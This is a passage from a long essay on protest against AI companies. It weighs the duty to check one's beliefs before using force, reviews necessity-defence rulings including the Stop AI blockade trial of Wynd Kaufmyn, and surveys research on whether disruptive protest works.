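Bryan limits his argument to civil disobedience, though he thinks parts of it apply to some uncivil forms. The argument seems to apply to force as well. Someone who uses force also imposes a burden without institutional authority, and owes her victim a justification that he could not reasonably reject. Since the duty to check grows with the burden, she has the same duty as the protester, but a much stricter one. If she killed someone who might live another 40 years, he would lose about 350,000 hours. If further checking had a one-in-a-thousand chance of showing that she was wrong, it would be worth about 350 hours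 of her time, even if an hour of his life were no more valuable than an hour in traffic.

How much someone must check her beliefs before acting depends on how much time she has, which is why ordinary self-defence only seems to be a counterexample to this duty. A victim with seconds to live may fight back without consulting anyone because she can see the attack and has no opportunity to investigate, while a protester may need to spend weeks reading before she disobeys. Someone who plans to use force against a company over a future danger has as much time as the protester, so she can't claim the victim's excuse.

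Someone planning an attack also has more to check than someone planning a sit-in. A sit-in doesn't depend on the guilt of any particular employee, but an attack on an engineer needs evidence about what he does, what he knows and whether he is liable. The attacker can hardly test her plan by discussing it with people who disagree, because they would call the police. Snowden had a similar difficulty, but journalists could examine his documents afterwards and decide what they showed, whereas no later review can correct an attacker's mistake.

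Checking also does less to justify an attacker than a protester. If a protester checks carefully and turns out to be wrong, the driver has lost a morning to a reasonable mistake, and most people would think he could be asked to accept that occasionally. An engineer who has done nothing to forfeit his right not to be killed can't be asked to accept being killed, however carefully his attacker checked her beliefs. Likewise, in the earlier example, the homeowner's good evidence didn't take away the rights of the murderer's innocent twin.

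This apparent difference in kind probably comes from the size of the harm. People can reasonably accept a rule that lets others inconvenience them by mistake after checking carefully, but not one that lets others kill them over a disputed forecast. Careful checking could therefore justify the woman in sitting down in the lobby, but not in attacking anyone while the danger remains disputed, because checking would show her that well-informed people think there is no danger.

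## Court rulings on protesters who claimed to be preventing harm

A protester who chains a company's door shut has usually committed an offence, however carefully she checked her beliefs beforehand. Some protesters therefore plead *necessity*, a defence for people who break the law to prevent a greater harm, such as a lost hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. A protester in the street can simply argue that a danger deserves more attention than it gets, but to plead necessity she has to argue that there was an emergency and that she had to break the law to avert it. Someone who uses defensive force has to make nearly the same argument.

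Stop AI, a protest group that wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, announced a trial over its 2024 blockades. It planned to plead necessity, "meaning our actions were justified because OpenAI is building something that could kill everyone".

### What a defendant has to prove

California's version of the defence matters most for protests at AI companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco. In *People v. Hsiung*, an animal rights case, the California Court of Appeal set out the standard jury instruction (Animal Legal & Historical Center, 2026). The defendant must prove six things, most of which resemble conditions of defensive force.

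| What the defendant must prove | Nearest idea in the ethics of defence |
|---|---|
| She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil | A real threat, and imminence |
| She had no adequate legal alternative | The necessity condition |
| She did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided | Proportionality |
| She actually believed the act was necessary | Belief-relative permissibility |
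| A reasonable person would have believed it too | Evidence-relative permissibility |
| She did not substantially contribute to the emergency | The rule against provoking an attack and then claiming self-defence |

The test is what a reasonable person would have believed, so a mistaken defendant can still win. Someone who breaks a car window to rescue a baby that turns out to be a lifelike doll could plead necessity if the doll would have fooled most people. A disputed threat isn't automatically excluded, because reasonable people can disagree about whether a threat is real.

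The necessity defence doesn't require the person harmed to be liable. A hiker in danger may break into a cabin even though its owner has done nothing wrong. The plea is therefore a legal version of the lesser-evil justification, and a protester who uses it doesn't need to show that the staff she shut out share any blame for the danger.

None of the six elements concerns publicity, persuasion or accepting punishment. However, *People v. Lovercamp* (1974), which the *Hsiung* court discusses, required two features of civil disobedience, nonviolence and surrender to the authorities. A woman had escaped from prison to avoid a sexual attack by other inmates. The court allowed her a limited necessity defence only if she had faced a specific threat in the immediate future with no realistic hope of lawful help, had used no violence against innocent people, and had reported to the authorities as soon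 as she was safe. She had to meet every condition, so nonviolence and surrender could not make up for a weak case about the threat.

Before a jury can consider a necessity defense, a judge must decide whether the defendant has enough evidence for it. In California, the judge may keep the defense from the jury if the defendant lacks substantial evidence on any one of its six elements. Protesters often lose at this stage, so courts have said much more about imminence and legal alternatives than about whether the dangers were real.

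### Distant and uncertain dangers

In *State v. Warshow* (1979), the Vermont Supreme Court considered a protest at the gate of the Vermont Yankee nuclear power plant. The plant had closed for repairs and refuelling, and the protesters wanted to stop workers from restarting it. They argued that low-level radiation, nuclear waste and a possible accident justified their trespass. The trial judge kept this defence from the jury, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision.

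The majority thought that radiation and waste were long-term hazards, so the protesters had time to act lawfully. An accident could happen suddenly, but the majority understood the protesters to be claiming only that one was possible, and it held that necessity covers only harm that is reasonably certain to occur. Justice Billings dissented. The defendants had offered expert testimony that this plant was defective and could melt down if it restarted, and he thought a jury should have heard it.

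Reasonable certainty is a strict standard. Suppose a man smells gas in his neighbour's locked house and puts the chance of an explosion at one in ten. Most people would let him break a window, because a broken window does much less harm than an explosion. He also has good reason to think that breaking the window will let the gas out, and no time to ask anyone's permission. If an engineer had told him that the pipe might start leaking in three years, he would have no excuse for breaking in today. A protester who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent would therefore need more than those odds to show that she is in the same position.

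So the majority's point about time is more persuasive than its point about certainty. But three years' notice is of little use if nobody with authority will look at the pipe. The protesters in *In re Weller*, a 1985 California case, had trespassed at a nuclear missile factory. They lost because they hadn't shown that they lacked an adequate lawful alternative. The judge allowed that people may later see some unlawful acts as necessary. Until then, he wrote, people who defy the law "must be prepared to bear the short-term consequences of their actions".

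### When preparation counts against the defendant

Wayne Hsiung, the defendant in the 2026 case, had done much of what a duty to check one's beliefs would require. He co-founded Direct Action Everywhere, a group that enters farms without permission to film the animals and remove those it thinks are suffering. In July 2016 the group began investigating Sunrise Farms, a California egg farm with about 800,000 hens. Hsiung showed the footage to a veterinarian, who thought it showed severe overcrowding and visible illness. He also got a written opinion from a criminal law professor that a rescuer should be able to plead necessity, and reported the farm to the authorities, who did nothing. In May 2018 he and several hundred activists entered the farm.

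The Court of Appeal treated this preparation as evidence that there had been no emergency. Hsiung himself had said that these "were not hasty decisions". The judges quoted a dictionary that defines an emergency as something unforeseen, and noted that the activists had hired experts, trained volunteers and timed the rescue to coincide with a conference. They also doubted that he had run out of lawful options. California lets anyone who suspects animal cruelty make a sworn complaint to a magistrate, who must issue a warrant if satisfied that the suspicion is reasonable. There was no evidence that Hsiung had tried this.

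The point about the sworn complaint seems fair. The argument from planning is weaker, since people can foresee an emergency and prepare for it, as they do before a hurricane. It also makes it harder for a protester who reads both sides for a month before acting to plead necessity, even though she has a better moral case than one who acts on impulse. A court could avoid this by asking what lawful steps she could have taken during the month, and whether they had any chance of working.

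Hsiung's research did help him with a different defence, mistake of law. The jury had convicted him of conspiracy and of trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, both of which require proof of a specific intent. The Court of Appeal held that an honest mistake about the law could show that he lacked that intent. The jury should therefore have heard that lawyers had wrongly told him necessity would justify the rescue. The court reversed those two convictions but upheld a third, for refusing to leave the property, because a mistake about the law is no defence to that crime.

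The quality of the advice matters, though. In *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, a commentary for farm owners, Simpson warns that an opinion from an animal rights lawyer who starts from the desired result will probably undermine a claim of good faith. A protester who consults only experts she already agrees with probably undermines her claim too.

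### Harms that the law permits

Courts are also reluctant to call something an evil when legislators have allowed it. A California court refused the defence to a man who had committed crimes while demonstrating outside an abortion clinic, because abortion was a protected right. Another refused it to a woman who kept dozens of cats to save them from euthanasia, which state law expressly authorised. In *Warshow*, Justice Hill agreed with the majority's result because lawmakers had already weighed the risks of nuclear power and approved it, and he didn't think a jury should weigh them again.

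The reasoning does not apply neatly to AI, because legislators who have never passed a law about superintelligence haven't weighed its risks as Congress weighed those of nuclear power. Still, the abortion case is a useful test for anyone who wants courts to accept the defence for AI protesters. If sincere belief in a great evil were enough, the defence would also have covered the man outside the clinic, who believed that people inside were killing innocent human beings.

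The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers the western United States, went further in *United States v. Schoon* (1991). About thirty people had entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, splashed fake blood around and obstructed its work, in protest at American spending in El Salvador. The court held that necessity is never available for *indirect* civil disobedience, in which protesters break a law, or obstruct a policy, that is not itself the object of their protest. It gave several reasons:

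- The existence of a lawful government policy is not a harm that a court can recognise.
- An indirect act is unlikely to end the evil by itself. Fake blood in Tucson does nothing to stop a war in El Salvador.
- Congress can always change the policy, so lawful campaigning is always an alternative.

The claim about Congress is too strong, because a remedy exists but may not come in time to help anyone. Kimberley Brownlee objects to treating indirect disobedience, which breaks a law other than the one being protested, as inferior. Her *Expert Report* (2023), from a climate case in British Columbia where a court accepted parts of her evidence, argues that direct disobedience is sometimes impossible or unconscionable. On her view, a restrained and conscientious act of indirect disobedience, done as a last resort, has as good a claim to justification as Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her seat.

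A protester who chains an AI company's door shut is hard to classify under *Schoon*. She doesn't object to trespass law, but unlike the protesters in the tax office, she obstructs the work she opposes. *Schoon*'s reasoning about causation still weakens her defense, because closing one office for a few hours is unlikely to prevent a catastrophe by itself. *Schoon* doesn't bind state courts, so her local court can reject it.

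### Two cases about oil pipelines

In October 2016, climate activists shut off several pipelines that carried Canadian oil into the United States. In Minnesota, a trial judge agreed to let Annette Klapstein and her co-defendants argue necessity, and the prosecution appealed before the trial. In *State v. Klapstein* (2018), the state's Court of Appeals let the decision stand on the narrow ground that the prosecution hadn't shown the defence would seriously damage its case. A dissenting judge thought the case was about trespass and damaged property, not global warming.

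The trial judge acquitted the defendants after the prosecution presented its evidence, because that evidence did not prove they had damaged the pipeline. The jury therefore never considered necessity, and calling the case a victory for the necessity defence overstates the result.

*State v. Ward* (2019) is a stronger precedent. Ken Ward shut off a pipeline in Washington State, and a jury convicted him of burglary after the trial judge excluded his necessity defence. The Washington Court of Appeals reversed, holding that the judge had violated Ward's constitutional right to present a defence. Washington's necessity defence requires that the defendant reasonably believed the crime was needed to avoid or reduce a harm, that this harm was greater than the one the crime caused, that the defendant was not responsible for creating it, and that there was no reasonable legal alternative. It does not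 separately require the harm to be imminent. Ward offered evidence about the effects of climate change, his decades of lawful campaigning, and occasions on which civil disobedience had worked. The court thought a jury should decide whether his belief was reasonable.

The court found only that a jury could reasonably have believed Ward, not that he was right. In 2021 the Washington Supreme Court similarly let a man who had blocked trains carrying coal and oil argue that lawful alternatives had proved futile. Hsiung relied on that decision, but the California court said it disagreed with the decision to the extent that it conflicted with California cases.

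Ward also had an advantage that someone protesting AI lacks, because scientists overwhelmingly agree that burning oil warms the climate. He could therefore focus on whether his protest would help. That was still difficult to show, since closing one pipeline for a few hours makes almost no difference to global emissions. He used evidence about the history of civil disobedience to suggest that a small act could prevent harm by changing what other people do. His claim of prevention therefore depended on how well disruptive protest persuades people.

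### Defences removed before the jury sat

British judges have also kept arguments about danger away from juries. Just Stop Oil (2026), a climate campaign, describes the case of two of its supporters, Daniel Knorr and Noah Crane. In October 2023, three weeks after the government approved a large new North Sea oil field, they sprayed orange paint on the Radcliffe Camera, a historic library at Oxford University. The paint was water-based, and the university spent £2,984.83 removing it.

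Before the trial in September 2026, Judge Gledhill ruled out both defences the defendants wanted to use. One was proportionality, the argument that convicting them would excessively restrict the right to protest. The other was belief in consent. English law excuses someone who damages property in the honest belief that the owner would have agreed if they had known the circumstances, and some climate protesters had argued that owners would agree if they understood the climate crisis. In 2024 the Court of Appeal blocked most such arguments by holding that the relevant circumstances do not include the merits of the protester's cause.

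According to the campaign, the judge said he could suspend the sentences if both pleaded guilty, and warned that they might otherwise go to prison. Crane pleaded guilty. Knorr did not, and had to address the jury alone after the defence barrister withdrew. Both nevertheless received suspended sentences, 16 weeks for Crane and 20 for Knorr, with unpaid work and costs.

The jury's papers included an academic article warning that climate change could threaten organised society. But the judge told the jurors that the case was not about whether Knorr's beliefs about climate change were right. A jury can therefore hear evidence about a danger without having the legal power to acquit because of it.

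In another British case, over a protest at the defence company Teledyne, the judge ruled out necessity and several other defences only after the jury had heard all the evidence, according to The Canary, a left-wing news site sympathetic to such protesters. The defendants dismissed three of their four barristers and spoke to the jury themselves.

### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

The only protester so far known to have stood trial in San Francisco for blockading an AI company is Wynd Kaufmyn, a member of Stop AI who had taught engineering at City College of San Francisco for 40 years. On 22 February 2025, members of the group chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters on Third Street and sat down in front of it. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* gives the prosecution's account of what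 followed. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters that they were on private property and could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain.

The blockade was mild. The chain stayed on for a limited time on a weekend, and the District Attorney doesn't mention any injuries. But the offer to let the protesters use the pavement weakened a necessity plea, because it gave them a lawful way to deliver their message. They needed to stay only to obstruct the company.

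Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity and subpoenaed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Levy (2025), in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, reports that someone served the group's subpoena on Altman on stage at a public event. A court quashed it in December 2025. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) adds that she hoped to reissue it, and that she explained the blockade partly by quoting Altman's remark that the worst outcome of AI development would be "lights out for all of us". His testimony might have helped the defence show that a reasonable person could fear the technology, but it would have done little to show that the danger was imminent or that Kaufmyn had no lawful alternative.

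Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for the defence about how difficult it is to guarantee that future AI systems will be safe. Weeks earlier he had testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. OpenAI had asked the judge in that case to exclude him, and The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* reports that its lawyers called his views "speculative" and "alarmist". The federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, restricted his testimony. She told Musk's lawyer that Russell could testify to "the risks I've found credible", according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. Musk's claims didn't depend on whether AI might kill everyone, and the Associated Press's *OpenAI Avoided a Costly Court Loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that she didn't want the trial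 to become a debate about AI's dangers. The danger was far more relevant to Kaufmyn's case because of her reasons for acting.

### What the jury may have considered

Published reports do not settle whether Judge Michael Begert let the jury acquit Kaufmyn on grounds of necessity. He had not yet decided when the trial opened on 1 June 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* says that the jurors rejected her argument that the blockade was necessary, which suggests that they could have accepted it. But the District Attorney's announcement of the verdict does not mention necessity, and neither it nor the local coverage describes the judge's instructions.

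Russell's appearance doesn't settle the matter either, since the Oxford jury received a paper about climate change after the judge had ruled out the defences. The Court of Appeal, whose published decisions bind California's trial courts, had decided *Hsiung* only a month before the trial, and a blockade by an organised group with a chain and a padlock looks planned. Judge Begert therefore had a strong reason to refuse the instruction. *Hsiung* might still have helped Kaufmyn on the charge of trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, but only if she honestly thought that the law permitted the blockade. Russell could explain why Kaufmyn feared AI, but not why she would have thought the blockade was legal. The trial transcript would show what the jurors were free to decide.

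Kaufmyn would have had difficulty proving necessity in any case. In the Democracy Now! interview *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, she said from jail that AI was already contributing to surveillance, job losses, suicides and killings, and that future systems might kill everyone. The present harms come closer to being an emergency, but locking one office door would hardly reduce them. The future harm is grave enough to outweigh almost any trespass, but she would have had to show that it was imminent. She could not have combined the two, because a defendant must show that the same danger is both imminent and serious enough to justify the offense.

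She also described her purpose as sounding the alarm, which is a reason to seek attention rather than to stop the company's work. If that was her purpose, she could defend the blockade by claiming only that the public was neglecting a serious risk. That claim would not support a necessity defence unless she could show, as Ward tried to, that raising the alarm was itself a way of averting the harm.

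### The verdict and the sentence

In June 2026, the jury convicted Kaufmyn of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. "Riot" is a legal category here, and nobody has described the sit-in as violent. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports Mishaan's statement that the judge then dismissed the business interference charge "because of first amendment issues", referring to the US Constitution's protection of free speech. If her account is right, the other three convictions remain, including the trespass conviction, which requires intent to interfere with the business.

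On 22 June the group announced that Kaufmyn had been sentenced to 14 days in jail and would serve seven because of credits for time in custody. She could work off her fines and fees through 128 hours of community service, and she had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan said they would challenge the stay-away order. Kaufmyn, by then 69, began her sentence on 14 August. IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ* describes it as the first jail sentence linked to an anti-AI protest.

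No appeal against the conviction seems to have been reported by late 2026. The outcome of the related cases is also unclear. A court postponed a hearing for Guido Reichstadter, another Stop AI member facing charges over a blockade, from 21 November to 5 December 2025. Kaufmyn was still the first member to stand trial in the city.

### How much a verdict can prove

The District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict sent "a resounding message" rejecting the idea that protesters can endanger public safety for a cause. Kaufmyn said the verdict made her disappointed in humans, given what Russell had told the jury. Both seem to read too much into it, because a jury in a criminal case gives no reasons. If the judge gave no instruction on necessity, the jurors had to convict once the prosecution had proved the offences, whatever they thought about AI. If he did give one, they may have rejected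 any of its six elements. For example, a juror could have believed all of Russell's testimony and still thought that Kaufmyn should have moved to the pavement.

Acquittals are no easier to interpret. Knorr reminded the Oxford jury of protesters who had damaged property at King's College London in 2017 to make it divest from fossil fuels. He said that they had caused more damage and had no legal defence left, but their jury had acquitted them anyway. Judge Gledhill presided over both trials. The climate science had changed little between them, but the jurors, defendants and building were different, so the different verdicts are poor evidence about whether either protest was right.

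*L3Harris Protesters Found Innocent of Law-Breaking*, an account by the campaign group World BEYOND War, describes a recent American case against protesters who obstructed the arms manufacturer L3Harris. The judge turned the criminal charges into civil ones, allowed the protesters to argue necessity, and found them not responsible on every count. He explained the decision in a single sentence that didn't say whether necessity was the reason.

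A verdict shows what a group of ordinary people will accept under a particular set of rules after hearing both sides. That is some evidence about whether the people a protester burdens could reasonably reject her justification, though jurors are not the people who were locked out. A verdict can't settle whether AI is dangerous, because jurors have no special knowledge of the subject and may never have to answer the question. It also can't settle whether the act was right. Courts need rules that work for everyone who claims to be preventing a disaster, including the man at the abortion clinic, so they have good reason to refuse the defence even to some people who morally deserve it.

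Brownlee, drawing on the work of Jeremy Horder, proposes an excuse for protesters with deep and sincere convictions. It would let a court treat Kaufmyn leniently without ruling on the future of AI, but it would also cover a sincere protester who never looked at the evidence. Judges can already show some leniency in sentencing. Kaufmyn could have received up to a year in jail but served a week.

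## Experiments and historical data on whether disruptive protest works

Wynd Kaufmyn said she blockaded OpenAI to sound the alarm, and Ken Ward wanted a jury to hear about occasions when civil disobedience had worked. Both relied on claims about the effects of protest, which researchers can test.

The ethical arguments also depend on whether these tactics work. A protester in the lobby can say that she leaves the decision to the public, but this is a weak excuse for disrupting people's morning if the protest makes nobody reconsider. The case for violence fails if attacks set the cause back, even when the danger is real.

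Protest can work by attracting attention, raising support for the cause, or changing what the target does. People often confuse these effects. A blockade could lead the evening news, make most viewers dislike the protesters and leave the company's plans unchanged.

### Attention

Disruption attracts a lot of attention. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, counted how often British newspapers mentioned the climate group between March 2022 and March 2025. Just Stop Oil was small, but it got considerably more coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth. In April 2023 Extinction Rebellion, which had moved away from disruption, held a march in London at least a hundred times the size of Just Stop Oil's largest protest, but Just Stop Oil's actions that month still overshadowed it.

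The group's demand received much less attention. Only about 14 per cent of the articles that mentioned Just Stop Oil also mentioned oil and gas licences, and the most common subject label was "Civil Unrest". In July 2023 the researchers surveyed a non-representative sample of 250 people. While 83 per cent had heard of the group, only 17 people could say roughly what it wanted, which was an end to *new* fossil fuel projects. Repetition seems to have made the coverage less clear about this demand. In April 2022, 19 of the 27 *Guardian* articles about the group stated it clearly, but in June 2023 only two of 34 did.

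The protests may still have helped to put licensing on the agenda. The number of articles mentioning oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, following a rise in mentions of Just Stop Oil. But the government was also promoting new licences that summer and using the group to attack the opposition, so the protests were not the only cause.

Violent protest gets even more coverage, but the coverage tends to be about riots. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow 2020) compared Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 with about 275,000 front-page headlines. More nonviolent protest on one day predicted more headlines and speeches in Congress about civil rights the next, while more violent protest predicted headlines and speeches about riots. When police attacked peaceful marchers, the coverage grew and stayed focused on rights.

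In *Legitimacy in the Repertoire of Contention*, a 2026 interview study, Black Lives Matter activists said that riots could damage the movement's image but were needed to get media attention. Wasow's data suggest that they are right about the attention, but coverage does little for a cause if it is about something else.

Public attention also fades. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5 per cent in December 1962 to 48 per cent by the middle of 1963, then fell almost as quickly.

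### Support for the cause

In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments, three of them preregistered, meaning they published their plans in advance. According to the psychology site Psyciencia, 3,399 people took part. Participants who learned that a movement had used extreme tactics, such as blocking highways or vandalising property, supported it less than those who learned of milder tactics. The result held for animal rights, anti-Trump and anti-abortion protests. Participants thought the extreme acts immoral, felt less connected to the movement and identified with it less. According to PsyPost's *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (2020), the researchers acknowledge that the public may sometimes think such acts justified, and that protesters don't always want public support.

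James Ozden, in a critique headed *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that everyone in these experiments reads about a protest, whereas in real life people rarely hear about mild ones. A disruptive protest could therefore persuade a smaller share of the people who hear about it and still persuade more people overall.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 50,000 people hear about a march and one in 50 comes to support the cause. The march gains 1,000 supporters. If two million people hear about a blockade and one in 200 is persuaded, the blockade gains 10,000. But if it instead puts off one in 200, it loses 10,000, and the extra attention makes things worse. Ozden's objection therefore helps the protester only if her blockade wins over more people than it repels.

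To find out whether disruptive protest works, researchers have to compare it with no protest at all. A preprint, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, made that comparison and found that extreme tactics reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax, with larger reductions for more extreme tactics. However, Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies in which Nylund and colleagues asked 178 Australian students and 511 British adults to read about either a peaceful rally or a blockade with spray paint. The extreme tactics could alienate people from the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that they reduced support for climate action or the wider movement.

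Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, suggest why the evidence is so mixed. Most of the studies that found harm were laboratory experiments with fictional groups, while most that found no harm looked at real groups over time. An experiment measures a person's first reaction, which may be mainly annoyance, but people who keep seeing a real group may get used to it. If this is right, the experiments may better predict reactions to a new cause such as AI, since many people who see an AI protest will be seeing one for the first time.

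Just Stop Oil's record fits the idea that people can dislike protesters without turning against their cause. In a 2023 survey that Berglund and colleagues commissioned, only 16 per cent of people viewed the group favourably, yet 82 per cent agreed that climate change was an important issue, and concern stayed high throughout the campaign. Opinion did turn for a while against the group's demand for a ban on new licences. More people supported the ban than opposed it in May 2023, more opposed it by July, and supporters were ahead again by February 2025. Conservative voters accounted for most of the shift. The researchers think that government arguments about energy security explain it better than the protests do, but they cannot show what opinion would have been without Just Stop Oil.

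*Out of the labs and into the streets*, a paper on protests by environmental scientists, describes a German study that followed the same people over time. It found that concern about the climate rose after protests, by about as much whatever the type of protest. A blockade is hard to justify if a legal march does as much good. The same paper cites an experiment in which people thought a risk more serious when a scientist committed civil disobedience over it. An AI researcher who gets arrested might therefore be more persuasive than a retired teacher who does the same.

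The argument from persuasion requires that disruption help people tell true warnings from false ones, but none of these studies measures whether it does. In Feinberg's experiments, protesters lost support across causes with opposite politics, which suggests that people were reacting more to the tactics than to the merits. Disruption may therefore reduce support for protesters with good evidence as much as for those with none.

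### Radical groups and their moderate allies

The positive radical flank effect, to which Lai appealed, may work because radicals make moderates look more reasonable. The idea comes from the sociologist Herbert Haines, who studied donations to seven major civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. Waging Nonviolence (2022), a magazine that supports such movements, treats his findings as good evidence for the effect. But such historical data can't easily show what caused what, because moderates may gain support for some other reason, and radicals may then turn to harsher tactics to get noticed.

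Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested whether a radical group increases support for a moderate one in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone. The researchers varied the first group's aims and tactics. In the animal rights experiment, the group with radical tactics blocked the offices of meat producers and poured blood on delivery trucks. In the climate experiment, it damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

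Radical tactics by the first group raised average support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment, which used a different scale. Radical aims made little difference. The effect is real but small, with each gain about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). In the animal rights experiment, the group using radical tactics lost about four times as much support as the moderate group gained. Support for the movement's broader goals didn't change in either experiment.

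The researchers point out that their design made a positive result more likely, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession and could easily contrast them. In real life, opponents can also persuade the public that the two groups are really the same.

The best-known field evidence comes from Ostarek and colleagues (2024), who surveyed 1,415 British people before and after a wave of Just Stop Oil protests in 2022. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) reports that support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4 to 53.7 per cent, equivalent to about two million more supporters. The fund pays for disruptive climate protest, so it has an interest in the result. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, which makes it more plausible that the protests caused the rise. But the researchers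 had no comparison group that missed the protests, and the surveys were only about two weeks apart.

Other tests give weaker or conflicting results. The preprint on extreme tactics found no gain for a moderate climate group. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave people invented newspaper articles about protests. Radicals increased support for the moderates in a British experiment about a university's catering, but in an American one about fracking, the main effect was reduced support for the radicals.

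Mayrhofer and colleagues looked for the effect in eight German news outlets, using a language model to rate 2,376 articles and about 225,000 readers' comments. They checked a sample of its ratings against human ratings. The moderate group was Fridays for Future, which mostly held authorised demonstrations, and the radical one was Last Generation, which blocked roads. When coverage of Last Generation rose over a month, articles became more favourable to Fridays for Future, and so did comments in left-leaning outlets. Comments in right-leaning outlets became less favourable. These patterns did not last over longer periods.

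A blockade might make a respectable AI safety charity slightly more popular for a few weeks, mainly among people already inclined to agree with the protesters. This could be a small reason in favour of an otherwise justified blockade, but it is a poor reason for hurting anyone, since none of these experiments tested a serious attack on a person.

### Votes, regimes and violence

Wasow also measured how protests affected presidential elections. He compared American counties within 100 miles of a protest with similar counties further away, looking mainly at counties where at least 90 per cent of residents were white. He treated the Democratic vote as a rough measure of support for Black Americans' interests.

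| Counties near a protest | Change in the Democratic share of the vote |
|---|---|
| Nonviolent protests, elections of 1964 to 1972 | up about 1.6 points |
| Violent protests, elections of 1964 to 1972 | down 2.2 to 5.4 points |
| Violent protests in April 1968, direct comparison | down 1.6 to 1.8 points |
| Violent protests in April 1968, using rainfall | down 5.6 to 7.9 points |

The rainfall method deals with the problem that riots don't happen at random. After Martin Luther King was assassinated in April 1968, there were 137 violent protests. Rain keeps people indoors, so some counties had less unrest because the weather was bad, and comparing them with dry counties is a little like running an experiment.

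The comparison is fair only if rain affected votes only through its effect on unrest. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* lists 194 potential violations of this condition in research that uses weather this way. Wasow partly answers the objection by showing that rainfall before the assassination and later in April, when there was little unrest, did not predict votes. But the rainfall estimates are at least three times as large as the direct ones, so I trust the direct estimates more.

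Wasow then simulated the 1968 election without the violent protests, using a cautious estimate of their effect, about two points. The Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about 75 per cent of 10,000 simulations. Wasow assumed in the simulations that the effect was real, so the 75 per cent figure is not the probability that the violence elected Nixon.

Some evidence points the other way. Wasow cites a study by Enos, Kaufman and Sands, which found that violent protest in Los Angeles mobilised some voters and increased support for education spending. Other researchers have linked the unrest of the 1960s to higher welfare spending under some conditions. Wasow thinks violence can win such concessions while also increasing support for repression. He adds that his results come from a period with more than 750 violent protests, and that fewer might have had a different effect or none.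 Ryan Enos, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, warns against applying the findings to the present, because racial politics have changed and the destruction was far greater then.

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2008) compared all known major violent and nonviolent resistance campaigns from 1900 to 2006. About 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about 26 per cent of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that peaceful campaigns attract more people and more easily win over the government's own supporters, including soldiers and police, while armed campaigns have fewer active members and give the government an excuse to hit back.

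Although a quarter of the violent campaigns succeeded, these figures suggest that a milder method usually had the better chance. If the comparison is sound, violence would often fail the necessity condition. But the campaigns did not choose their methods at random. People may take up arms mainly where the government is most brutal and peaceful protest has already failed, and then violence would have a worse record without being a worse choice. The data also cover major campaigns, so they may leave out peaceful groups that never grew. The average may not apply to everyone. Dollbaum, Borbáth and Dollbaum re-examined a 2022 study by Manekin and Mitts of how likely ethnic minorities are to succeed when they protest peacefully.

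### Changing what the target does

Evidence that disruptive protest changes conduct is the hardest to find. Just Stop Oil ended its disruptive protests in March 2025, saying it had won, and the Labour government has kept its ban on new North Sea licences. But Berglund and colleagues say it is impossible to know whether any party would have taken a different position without the campaign. They also cite research on American environmental, anti-nuclear and peace movements, which found that protest rarely changed policy without favourable public opinion and political allies.

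Sometimes protest changes how the government treats protesters instead. Conservative ministers cited Just Stop Oil to justify tougher protest laws. In 2023 only 29 per cent of the public supported prison for disruptive but nonviolent protest in general, but in a 2024 poll a majority approved of the long sentences given to Just Stop Oil members. The new laws apply to protesters for any cause, so one group's tactics can make protest riskier for everyone.

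Research on protests against targets other than governments is mixed. Wasow cites Luders, who attributes the civil rights movement's local successes partly to the costs that protest imposed on businesses and politicians. Wasow also cites Rojas, who found that more disruptive Black-led protests at universities made it harder for sympathetic administrators to back the demands. Boycotts of shops and pressure on universities may be a better guide to protest at a company than uprisings against dictators.

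### Private laboratories

None of these studies examined protest against an AI company, so the protester has to judge how similar her case is.

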